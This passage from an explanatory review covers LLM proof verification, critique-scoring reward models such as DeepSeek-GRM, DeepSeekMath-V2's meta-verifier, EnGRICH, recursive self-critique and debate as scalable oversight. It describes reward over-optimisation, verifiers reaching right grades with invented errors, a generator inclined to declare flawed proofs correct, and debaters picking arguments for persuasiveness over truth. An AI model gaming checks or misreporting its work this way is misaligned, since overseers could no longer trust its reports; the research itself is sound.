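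Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, checked the rule against a larger set of human judgments. They used eight reviews by GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent OpenAI model, to mark solutions to university-level exercises. The model also saw a reference solution, which should make errors easier to find. Qualified mathematicians then judged 600 of the solutions without seeing the model's verdicts. The figures below are weighted to represent the full set of solutions.

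| Reviews reporting an error | Share of all solutions | Accepted by the mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| None of eight | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| One | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| Two to seven | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| All eight | 31.8% | 2.8% |

A lone objection was usually wrong. The mathematicians accepted 18.1% of the solutions that the any-objection rule rejected and found fault with 8.7% of those it accepted. The table implies that requiring two objections would have lowered the share of good solutions among those rejected to about 10% and raised the share of bad ones among those accepted to about 12%. Overall agreement with the mathematicians would have risen from 86% to about 89%.

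All eight reviews agreed on about 74% of the solutions, so the choice of rule could affect only the remaining quarter. Again, the errors seem more likely to be concentrated on certain solutions than to be independent across reviews.

Disagreement between human judges limits how precisely anyone can measure these rates. When two mathematicians judged the same 180 solutions, they agreed on whether to accept in 89% of cases. When both rejected a solution, they named the same step as the first error only 53% of the time, and their choices were within one step of each other 77% of the time. Experts may also show some of the gap between detecting a flaw and locating it that *C2-Faith* measured in model judges.

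### Solving problems with a strict checker

A strict checker is especially useful when the model can try again. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a solution, check it, revise it in response to the reported error, and repeat the process until the checker accepted the solution. They graded the resulting solutions to the six 2025 IMO problems by hand, out of 42 points.

| Method | Points | Tokens |
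|---|---|---|
| One solution, no checker | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision with progressive checks | 22 | 985,000 |

(The researchers count tokens in "equivalent output tokens", which give cheaper input tokens less weight.)

Most of the improvement came from Problem 3, where the score rose from 0 to 6 with simple checks and to 7 with progressive ones. On Problem 5, the score fell from 6 to 4 with both kinds of check. Six problems are very little evidence, and the test didn't include a loop with a single check for comparison, so some of the gain may come from revision alone. Huang and colleagues ran a second test three times, on 12 harder problems with known answers. Accuracy again rose as revision continued, although the model sometimes spoiled a correct solution.

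The any-objection rule suits such a loop because a false objection usually just leads to another attempt, while a missed error ends the search with a wrong proof. In the earlier example, one check would let through 70% of flawed proofs, and eight independent checks only 6%. But this protection weakens with repeated attempts. If the model submits ten flawed proofs, the chance that at least one gets through all eight checks is about 45%. This is another form of the over-optimisation problem in best-of-n, since the loop keeps searching until it finds a proof that passes every check.

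Checking this often is also expensive. Huang and colleagues measured the cost for two models, where the standard method is a single check.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Standard | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |
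| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Standard | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Simple, 12 checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.005 |

Progressive verification achieves most or all of the improvement with a fifth to a third of the tokens. This is a substantial reduction for systems that rely on many full checks, such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which runs 64 in parallel.

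An alternative to repeated checks is to have the model think for longer in a single check. Huang and colleagues could vary the length of reasoning only for GPT-5-mini. They report that simple and progressive verification both gave more accuracy per token than longer reasoning, but they show this as a curve and leave longer reasoning out of the cost table. They say parallel checks should also finish sooner than one long chain of thought, but this depends on having enough capacity to run them at once. In their timings, twelve checks took 79 seconds per proof, compared with 6 seconds for one.

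### Dividing a proof where its argument divides

Cutting a proof every few lines can separate a claim from the assumptions it needs. Pseudo-formalization, a method from Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford, instead divides a proof into self-contained modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary language. The structure comes from formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step, but nobody has to translate the mathematics into code.

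The system works in four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. Another call can compare the rewrite with the original and have the model correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results it cites are true.
3. A calibrator, which is another call to the model, reads all the reported errors and decides which ones count.
4. The system repeats the process, usually eight times, and keeps an error if any run reports it.

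In the olympiad solution about the set S, the faulty lemma becomes one module. The module lists the exact earlier result, that S can't contain both d and −d, as a premise, next to the argument that treats it as a stronger claim. The model can compare the two without reading the rest of the solution. Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if every module is short and the nesting is shallow, the text needed for one check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This helps because models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. The model could still misjudge a short module, and rewriting the proof into modules could silently repair the error that the check is supposed to find.

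The calibrator is necessary because dividing a proof into modules creates more chances for a false alarm. The Hard2Verify solutions had about ten modules each. If each module check had an independent 5% chance of inventing an error, 40% of correct proofs would receive at least one false objection in a single run, and 98% would receive at least one over eight runs. When Barkallah and colleagues kept the module checks but had the calibrator accept every objection, the system did worse than direct judging, in which the model reads the original proof and lists its errors. The user can tell the calibrator in words how strict to be, so it plays a role similar to CriticGPT's length modifier.

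The main tests compare the whole pseudo-formalization system with direct judging, pooling the same number of runs for each. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof, giving it better precision at a similar recall. On whole-proof verdicts alone, it rejected considerably more of the flawed proofs, but its precision was not consistently higher. Its clearest benefit on this benchmark is therefore more reliable identification of the faulty steps.

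The second benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench, contains 100 mathematical papers whose authors later disclosed errors, 109 in total. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors and had fewer unmatched reports. Its measured precision was low, but this is a lower bound, since a paper may contain real errors that its authors never noticed or mentioned. The benchmark also records only where each error is, so a verifier can get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason.

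FirstProofGradingBench uses reports by expert referees on AI-written proofs of research problems. A verifier has to quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it. With GPT-5.5, a single run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%, and direct judging found 54% with a precision of 76%. The benchmark has only 16 proofs and 24 errors, so the difference in recall is about three errors. GPT-5.5 also consolidated the referees' reports and decided which objections matched them, and it may have counted too many of its own objections as matches.

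Additional runs raised the recall of pseudo-formalization only from 66% to 71% and left that of direct judging essentially flat. When direct judging missed an error in these research proofs, it seems to have been almost certain to miss it again. Unlike drawing more samples, rewriting the proof changed which errors the model could find.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they removed parts of the system on Hard2Verify. Checking each step of the original solution in a separate call, without rewriting anything, took six runs and about 56 calls per solution to match the recall of one direct call. Showing the model the rewritten proof but asking for all the errors at once still beat direct judging. Most of the value therefore appears to come from the rewrite, and splitting the work into many calls helps mainly when combined with it. Huang and colleagues did find that checking chunks improved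 detection, but their chunks were usually longer than one step, and they scored only the final verdict. Checking the rewrite against the original improved results slightly, and skipping this check cut the cost by roughly a quarter.

### Choosing a threshold

The best number of checks under the any-objection rule depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let f be the share of proofs that are flawed, A the cost of accepting a flawed proof, and B the cost of rejecting a correct one. After n independent checks, one more is worthwhile, leaving aside its own price, if

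f · p · (1 − p)ⁿ · A > (1 − f) · q · (1 − q)ⁿ · B

The left side is the expected benefit from catching flaws that only the new check would catch. The right side is the expected loss from rejecting correct proofs that only the new check would reject. With p at 0.3, q at 0.05, half of the proofs flawed and both errors equally bad, the best number of checks is six. If accepting a flawed proof is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best number is fourteen.

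The any-objection rule makes most sense where errors are hard to find and someone can easily dismiss a bad objection, as when a mathematician reviews a paper before publication. It is a poor choice where wrongful rejections have serious consequences. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared rules over 16 sampled judgements, and replaced any rule that failed to meet the test's requirements with one that accepts everything. The any-objection rule scored zero in most settings, and voting did much better.

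A majority vote is preferable when a single check finds most flaws and its mistakes are close to random. If each check rejects 70% of flawed proofs and 5% of correct ones, a majority of eight independent checks rejects 81% of flawed proofs and almost no correct ones. A majority vote fails if most of the checks are too lenient or most are too strict. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), many automatic checkers wrongly rejected good room layouts. On the four tasks where they did this most, a plain majority was the worst or second-worst way to combine them.

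Using checkers from different companies may make their errors less similar. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search for a proof of an open problem in which a Gemini checker approved 3 of 12 attempts, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete". A GPT checker rejected all three. In other tasks, different models make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, on 84 cases that an automatic judge of written text got wrong, three language models from different developers repeated the error in 81, 80 and 81. Some of these cases may have faulty human labels, which would make any competent judge appear wrong, but a vote among the four would have changed almost none of the verdicts.

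## Scoring the critiques themselves: DeepSeek's reward model and proof verifier

A vote or an any-objection rule counts verdicts, so an invented error counts as much as a real one. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek built two systems in which a trained model scores the critiques themselves. The first is a general-purpose reward model that uses the scores to decide which critiques take part in a vote. The second checks mathematical proofs, and the scores form part of its reward during training, so it should get no reward for rejecting a bad proof for a false reason.

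### A reward model that writes its reasons

Most reward models read a request and an answer and return a bare number. They return the same number every time, so sampling them repeatedly gains nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model whose judgements vary from sample to sample because it writes them out. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, built on Google's Gemma-2-27B, reads a request with one or more answers and produces three things:

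- Principles: the criteria that matter for this request, with weights, such as 40% for a correct calculation and 20% for handling special cases.
- A critique of each answer against those principles.
- A score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote its own principles before judging a set of difficult chat comparisons, but its accuracy hardly changed (76.1% without them, 75.9% with them). Keeping only the principles that had led to the right verdict raised accuracy to 77.8%. This filtering requires knowing the right verdicts already, so the researchers trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles.

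Training had two stages. The researchers sampled three judgements of each question from an existing model and discarded the wrong ones, along with any question that the model got right all three times. They also collected judgements from a model that had been told which answer was best. Some of these took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning followed, with a simple reward for questions that have several answers:

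reward = 1 if the best answer gets a higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the critique is true.

### Adding the scores and filtering the samples

To combine k samples, the system adds up the scores that each answer received. If S_{i,j} is the score of answer i in sample j, the total is

S_i* = S_{i,1} + S_{i,2} + … + S_{i,k}

The software shuffles the order of the answers between samples, because judges often favour an answer because of its position. Adding scores preserves the size of the differences between answers, which a majority vote discards. Suppose three samples score two answers 8 and 7, 8 and 7, and 3 and 9. The first answer wins the vote by two to one, but the second has the higher total, 23 to 19. Whether the total gives a better result than the vote depends on whether the third critique found a serious flaw in the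 first answer or invented one.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model, the "meta RM", to rate each sample. It takes the request, the answers, the principles and the critique as input and returns a single number. By default, the system keeps the top-rated half of the samples and adds up only their scores.

In one of their examples, two answers give JavaScript code for a number sequence. For odd positions, the first answer mistakenly adds the position number, so it returns 11 instead of 8. The second answer is correct. Three samples judged the two answers as follows.

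| Sample | What the critique reports | Score of the faulty code | Score of the correct code | Meta RM rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mistake in both programs | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | A mistake in the faulty program only | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | A mistake in the faulty program only | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |

The plain totals are 20 and 27, so the correct code wins even with the invented mistake in the pool. Dropping sample 1 leaves 12 and 19. The winner and the margin stay the same, but none of the remaining critiques claims there is an error in the correct program.

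This example makes the filter look somewhat better than it is. The researchers trained the meta RM to predict whether a sample gives the best answer the top score, and sample 1 fails because it ends in a tie. A critique that scored the programs 5 and 8 while reporting a mistake in both would count as good. The meta RM may have learned to recognise false criticism, since false criticism often leads to a wrong ranking, but it was not directly trained to do so.

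### Greedy decoding against 8 and 32 samples

The tests measure how often the model picks the best answer, averaged over four benchmarks. They include a greedy baseline, which the main summary, code and proof experiments lacked.

| Samples | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|
| One, greedy decoding | 69.9% | – |
| One, temperature 0.5 | 67.9% | – |
| 8, temperature 0.5 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32, temperature 0.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

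Liu and colleagues report that plain voting over eight samples scores 2.7 points higher than a single random sample, and that voting with filtering scores 4.1 points higher. Compared with greedy decoding, the gains are 0.7 and 2.1 points. Plain voting over 32 samples beats one greedy judgement by only 1.1 points, so filtering the eight samples adds more (1.4 points) than sampling 24 more (0.4 points).

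Keeping several good critiques also worked better on average than keeping only the best one. With 32 samples, using only the judgement that the meta RM rated highest gave an average of 71.5%, while keeping the top 8 gave 72.7% and the top 16 gave 72.8%. But the single top judgement did best on PPE Correctness, a benchmark where one answer is right and the other wrong, at 65.2%. On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 65.2%, against 70.3% for the top 16. A plausible reason is that one critique can settle a factual question, whereas judging helpfulness benefits from several sets of principles.

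The filter also improved accuracy on mathematics and code much less than it did on average. Within PPE Correctness, with 32 samples, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.4% on a test of following explicit instructions. Accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 70.0% on competition mathematics, and from 49.9% to 50.8% on choosing between two programs, which is about the same as guessing. When the researchers supplied the correct solution, average accuracy on PPE Correctness rose to 91.6%. The model could compare an answer with a solution but often could not work out the solution itself, and sampling more critiques helped little with that.

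For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model, which writes no critiques. It scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, higher than DeepSeek-GRM's 63.2% with 32 filtered critiques. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models pick up hidden features of the answers. The result resembles the discriminator-critique gap. However, the ordinary model did badly on RMB, and its overall average was only 68.6%.

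CLoud, an earlier design, writes a critique and then has a separate component turn it into a score. Using eight samples instead of one raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the score barely changed even when the critique changed a lot. Much of what a critique says may therefore have no effect on the score.

The researchers also argue that sampling can replace a larger model. On Reward Bench, one of the four benchmarks, eight filtered samples from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 89.8%, and one greedy judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. But the larger version was fine-tuned on 50,000 judgements without any reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

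All of these figures measure agreement with the benchmark's preferred answers, and some of those preferences are doubtful. In one case that the researchers list as a failure, a user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in a chat are wrong. One answer admits that it has no live data and explains where to find it. The other lists new "real-time" prices, presumably made up. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the honest answer by 7 to 5, which counted as an error on the benchmark. Its critique did make a mistake, because it credited the other answer with accurate prices. But a filter trained to predict the benchmark's labels would learn to discard the critique because of its verdict, not because of that mistake.

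### The right grade for the wrong reason

For mathematical proofs, DeepSeek made the truth of the critique part of the training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, describes any errors and gives a grade: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample of them. If s is the expert's grade and s′ the verifier's, the reward in this first version was

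R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. As with DeepSeek-GRM, the reward does not depend on the reasons given for the grade. Because there are only three possible grades, a verifier can often give the right one without finding the error.

Consider a made-up proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. It correctly factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and notes that one of two neighbouring numbers is even, but it checks divisibility by 3 only for n = 2, 3 and 4, which doesn't establish it for every number. Suppose the expert grades the proof 0, and two analyses give the same grade. One contains the correct objection that three cases are not a proof, and the other contains the false claim that the factoring is wrong. Both earn the full reward because their grades match the expert's.

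Shao and colleagues fixed this with a meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors in an analysis exist and justify the grade. Experts rated the verifier's analyses at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. An analysis gets 0 if every error it reports is false and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all of them are real, as long as the wording is accurate and the grade fits the errors. This rating multiplies the old reward:

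R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

For the proof about n³ − n, assuming correct formatting and an accurate meta-verifier, the rewards are as follows.

| Analysis | Grade given | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cases don't prove the claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The factoring is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of these errors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
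| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a deliberate limit of the meta-verifier, which is instructed to treat a report of no errors as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. It therefore measures something close to precision, and only R_score can discourage missed errors. That works when the proof deserves 0, but if the expert had graded the proof 0.5, reporting no errors would earn 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as a correctly graded analysis with one real error and one invented one. The reward is therefore fairly lenient toward a verifier that reports no errors in a proof with small flaws.

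### From 0.85 to 0.96

Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the analyses of held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. Shao and colleagues do not give the accuracy figure.

Accuracy did not change, so the first verifier had been reaching the right grades about as often with worse reasons. Some of the errors it reported therefore can't have been what the grade depended on. Training improved the verifier's stated reasons but not its ability to tell good proofs from bad. The better reasons are still useful to someone who has to repair a proof.

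The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement. Some of the rise could come from analyses that score higher without being better, which is over-optimisation again. Ratings by experts who had not seen the meta-verifier's scores would settle this, but the researchers report none for this comparison.

The average also includes analyses that report no errors, and these should score 1 almost automatically. If they made up 40% of the analyses, the average for those that do report errors would have risen from 0.75 to about 0.93. A verifier can also raise its score by reporting only the error it is most sure of. The grade would still be right and precision would improve, but a reader would learn about fewer of the real errors. The researchers did not measure recall for individual errors.

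### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the model's proofs improve, their errors become harder for experts to find, and grading them takes longer. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by combining many analyses of each proof:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
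3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest grade. If at least k of these are valid, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis reports a valid error, the proof gets 1. In all remaining cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The researchers do not publish n, m or k. With n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, for example, five analyses might approve a proof, one might grade it 0.5 and two might grade it 0. If most of the five assessments of each analysis that gave a 0 confirm it, the proof gets 0, even though most of the analyses approved it.

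This vote only has to confirm an error that an analysis has already pointed out, which is much easier than voting on a whole proof, where the majority passes over errors that most checks miss. If a single assessment wrongly confirms an invented error 20% of the time, a majority of five independent ones does so about 6% of the time. This protection disappears if the assessments all misread the proof in the same way. Because the final verifier also does the meta-verification, the assessments might well share the mistake that led to the false report.

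This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figures. The main risk is in the fourth step, where a flawed proof gets the label 1 if none of the n analyses finds its error. The next version of the verifier then learns to approve that proof. Repeated sampling can add errors to the training data that the verifier usually misses but sometimes finds, but if the verifier never finds an error, it learns to treat it as correct.

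### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

The researchers also trained a generator to write proofs. When they asked it for a proof and an assessment of it together, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws, though it could use outside criticism.

To change this, they rewarded it for both parts. With s now standing for the verifier's grade of the proof and s′ for the grade the generator gives itself, the reward is

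R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

The generator receives no reward for a fatally flawed proof that it presents as correct. If it instead grades the same proof 0 and accurately describes the flaw, it receives 0.24. It receives 1 for a correct proof that it grades as correct. This is one of the few training methods aimed directly at making a model state the flaws in its own answer.

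The reward encourages the generator to admit only flaws that the verifier also finds. Suppose the generator detects a subtle error, but the verifier misses it and grades the proof 1. The generator then earns 1 if it claims the proof is correct, but only 0.76 if it admits the error and grades itself 0. The reward therefore discourages the generator from reporting flaws that the verifier misses, which are the ones people would most like to hear about.

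Shao and colleagues report that on problems the trained generator could not fully solve, it typically identified the real issues in its proofs, though they don't say how often. The generator's grades for its own proofs also helped select better ones. Across 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 olympiad, the proofs it graded highest scored well above the average attempt. DeepSeek's own verifier determined these scores by majority vote, so this test isn't independent either.

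Human experts did judge the final competition results. The system started each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in total. It kept the 64 best proofs, chose eight analyses of each, preferring those that reported errors, and wrote a revision for each pairing of a proof with an analysis. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Huang and colleagues estimate that a single olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls or more. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results show that the verifier can guide a search well, but not how much meta-verification contributed, because the search also used so much sampling, checking and revision.

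### Preference labels or human critiques as the standard

DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from experts' ratings of individual critiques, which are expensive to collect. Critic-RM, which Yu, Chen and colleagues presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, avoids that cost by having a model write its own critiques and then filtering them before training. The filter uses existing preference labels and keeps critiques whose scores agree with people's choice between two answers. Like DeepSeek-GRM's reward, it can let through a false critique that happens to favour the right answer, as a random guess between two answers would half the time.

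Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, make this objection to outcome-based training in general, and use critiques written by people as the standard instead. Their training set has 12,000 comparisons with a human critique and 48,000 with only a preference label. From the human critiques, a model learns to write a rubric for each new comparison, which lists the points that a good critique should cover. A second model then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under review. With m points matched, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is

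F = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point costs twice as much as a missing one. The reward model in training then receives

- −1 for an output in the wrong format,
- 0 for choosing the wrong answer,
- 1 + λF for choosing the right answer, where λ sets how much the critique matters.

The two JavaScript programs show how this differs from meta-verification. Suppose the rubric has four points: the first program adds the position number by mistake, the second handles odd positions correctly, and both programs get the starting values and the output format right (one point each). The critique that found a mistake in both programs matches three points and contradicts the one about odd positions, so F is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. If the rubric didn't mention how the second program handles odd positions, the invented mistake would contradict nothing in it, and F would be 1. DeepSeek's meta-verifier penalises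 invented errors but not missed ones, whereas EnGRICH penalises missed points, and penalises invented errors only when they contradict the rubric.

EnGRICH still gives a right choice a score of 1 when its critique is worthless, whereas DeepSeek's verifier would get 0 for a right grade with only invented errors. Li and colleagues give no credit for a good critique that ends in the wrong choice, because they worry that a model could learn to collect points for its critiques while neglecting its verdicts.

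When every sampled judgement picks the wrong answer, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. EnGRICH then shows the model the points it missed or got wrong and prompts it to revise, without revealing which answer is right. This precaution is sensible because Liu and colleagues saw models take shortcuts when the right answer was revealed.

Li and colleagues report that, on all seven benchmarks and with both models they trained, EnGRICH beat methods trained on preferences alone and earlier methods that reduce human critiques to a single score. The benchmarks measure whether the model prefers the right answer, so they are indirect evidence about the quality of its critiques. After training, the model writes one critique with greedy decoding and needs no rubric or second model. EnGRICH in effect selects critiques during training, whereas DeepSeek-GRM samples and filters them each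 time it runs.

The process also uses human critiques only indirectly. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, turned them into rubrics and labelled the critiques used to train the checker. For the 48,000 comparisons without a human critique, four fifths of the data, training rewards a rubric for scoring critiques that reached the right choice above those that reached the wrong one. The standard for the checker on these comparisons is therefore the same preference label that EnGRICH was meant to supplement.

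### Who checks the checker?

A meta-verifier can make mistakes too, and any model used to check it would also need checking. In each of these systems, the chain ends with people, who provide preferences, written critiques or expert ratings of analyses. Adding a level of checking makes sense only if people, or a more reliable model, can judge better at that level than they could judge the original answer.

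Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier with each level of critique. They recruited 32 graduates, most with experience in full-time data annotation, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some people answered the questions. Others read two of these answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique comparing them, and gave their own answer. Others read two of these critiques along with the original answers, then wrote a critique comparing the critiques and gave their own answer. People moved between roles, so ability was similar at each level.

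A judge of critiques benefits from all the compute used to write them, so the researchers compared each result with a majority vote of critiques that used roughly the same total compute.

| Subject | Answering | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of critiques, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
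| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rises at every step, and people were generally more confident and slightly faster. But one question is worth 1.6 points, so outside mathematics the critique of critiques beat the vote by less than two questions. A third level, tested in two subjects, reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best vote of equal effort, which is also a lead of only two or three questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that critique of critique is easier than critique. The data fit that claim, but they fit almost as well with the simpler explanation that people do better when they can read more of other people's work.

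The researchers then replaced the human-written material with output from two Qwen2.5 models. They chose questions that most participants found too hard, and removed those that a model always or never got right. The table shows how often people answered correctly after reading the model's work.

| Subject and model | No help | After the model's answers | After its critiques | After its critiques of critiques |
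|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Reading the model's answers helped a great deal. In three of the four cases, its critiques helped further, and in three of the four, the third level lowered accuracy. People were more accurate than the material they had just read in 10 of 12 comparisons, which is encouraging for human oversight of models that outperform them. The choice of questions probably helped, because the researchers had removed those on which the model always makes the same mistake. On such questions, its two answers agree, so there is nothing to compare.

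These experiments also measured only whether the final answer was right, not how often people recognised false critiques. DeepSeek's experts had to recognise them when rating the verifier's analyses.

In the last set of experiments, models took over the human role. One model answered mathematics problems and criticised its own work to various depths, and a critic model made the final judgement. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, then measured how well it picked the best of several answers. When the critic was smaller than the model it supervised, more levels of self-critique generally improved the result. When the critic was larger, judging the answers directly worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's self-critiques can mislead a stronger critic.

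## Debate: choosing the arguments that persuade a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Much of what they write is critique, because each model tries to show what is wrong with the other's case. Best-of-n selection keeps the sampled argument most likely to convince the judge, whether or not it is true. OpenAI's 2022 test of a two-step debate used a helpfulness score in place of the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran longer debates with human and model judges, and found that model judges chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The debaters were models from 2023, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

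### A story the judge cannot read

The debates were about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Both debaters had the full story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, while the judge had only the question, two possible answers and the transcript. Khan and colleagues chose questions that every reader got right with unlimited time but fewer than half got right after 45 seconds with the story. The wrong answer was the one readers had named as the most tempting alternative.

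Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The debaters presented their cases in the first round, attacked each other's arguments in the second and answered the attacks in the third. Both debaters received the same instructions except for the answer they had to defend, so they couldn't tell from their prompts which answer was right.

Debaters could support their claims with quotations. A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. This check catches invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context. Model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until the researchers wrote stricter instructions.

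The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge heard from only one model. This consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. The consultant had 300 words per turn, so that consultancy and debate transcripts contained about the same amount of argument.

### Selecting arguments and selecting critiques

Best-of-n worked as follows in each round:

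1. The debater writes n arguments for its answer, at a temperature of 0.8 for pools of up to 16 and 1.0 for a pool of 32.
2. The program checks the quotations.
3. GPT-4-Turbo, which has not seen the story, reads each argument next to a stock reply in which the opponent merely insists on being right. It then gives each answer a probability.
4. The debater uses the argument that earned its own answer the highest probability.

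In one example, a debater had to show that a story's narrator does not see a man called Ildwar Gorb as a hero. GPT-4-Turbo gave this answer a probability of 99.98% after reading one candidate argument and 95.4% after reading another, so the first was used in the debate. A misleading argument would score just as high if the judge believed it. The score also doesn't account for the opponent's actual reply, which might expose the argument's flaws.

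The second method, critique-and-refine, selects critiques. A critic with access to the story writes n critiques of one argument, GPT-4-Turbo rates how much each would help the debater win, and the debater revises its argument to address the top-rated one. If the story has no quotations that support the assigned answer, the critic is instructed to suggest a strategy that doesn't rely on them.

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament, in which each pair argued both sides of 291 questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches, and two other models later judged the same transcripts. The table shows how often the first-named debater won.

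| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best of 16 against one argument | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1: best of 4 against one argument | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best of 16 against best of 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best of 32 against best of 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best of 16 critiques, then revision, against one argument | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
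| GPT-4-Turbo: best of 4 arguments against best of 16 critiques, then revision | 56.6% | 55.7% | 53.0% |

Selecting arguments helped, up to a pool of about 16. Selecting a critique and then revising hardly helped GPT-4-Turbo, even with 16 critiques to choose from. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. This fits OpenAI's summary experiments, where choosing among finished answers also worked well. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The single arguments were sampled at temperature 0.4, so these experiments, too, did not test greedy decoding.

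The gains were usually largest when GPT-4-Turbo, which selected the arguments, also judged the debates. Some of the selected arguments may have matched that model's preferences without being better. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weaker judge, so its verdicts would probably have reflected less of any real improvement.

### The correct side and the incorrect side

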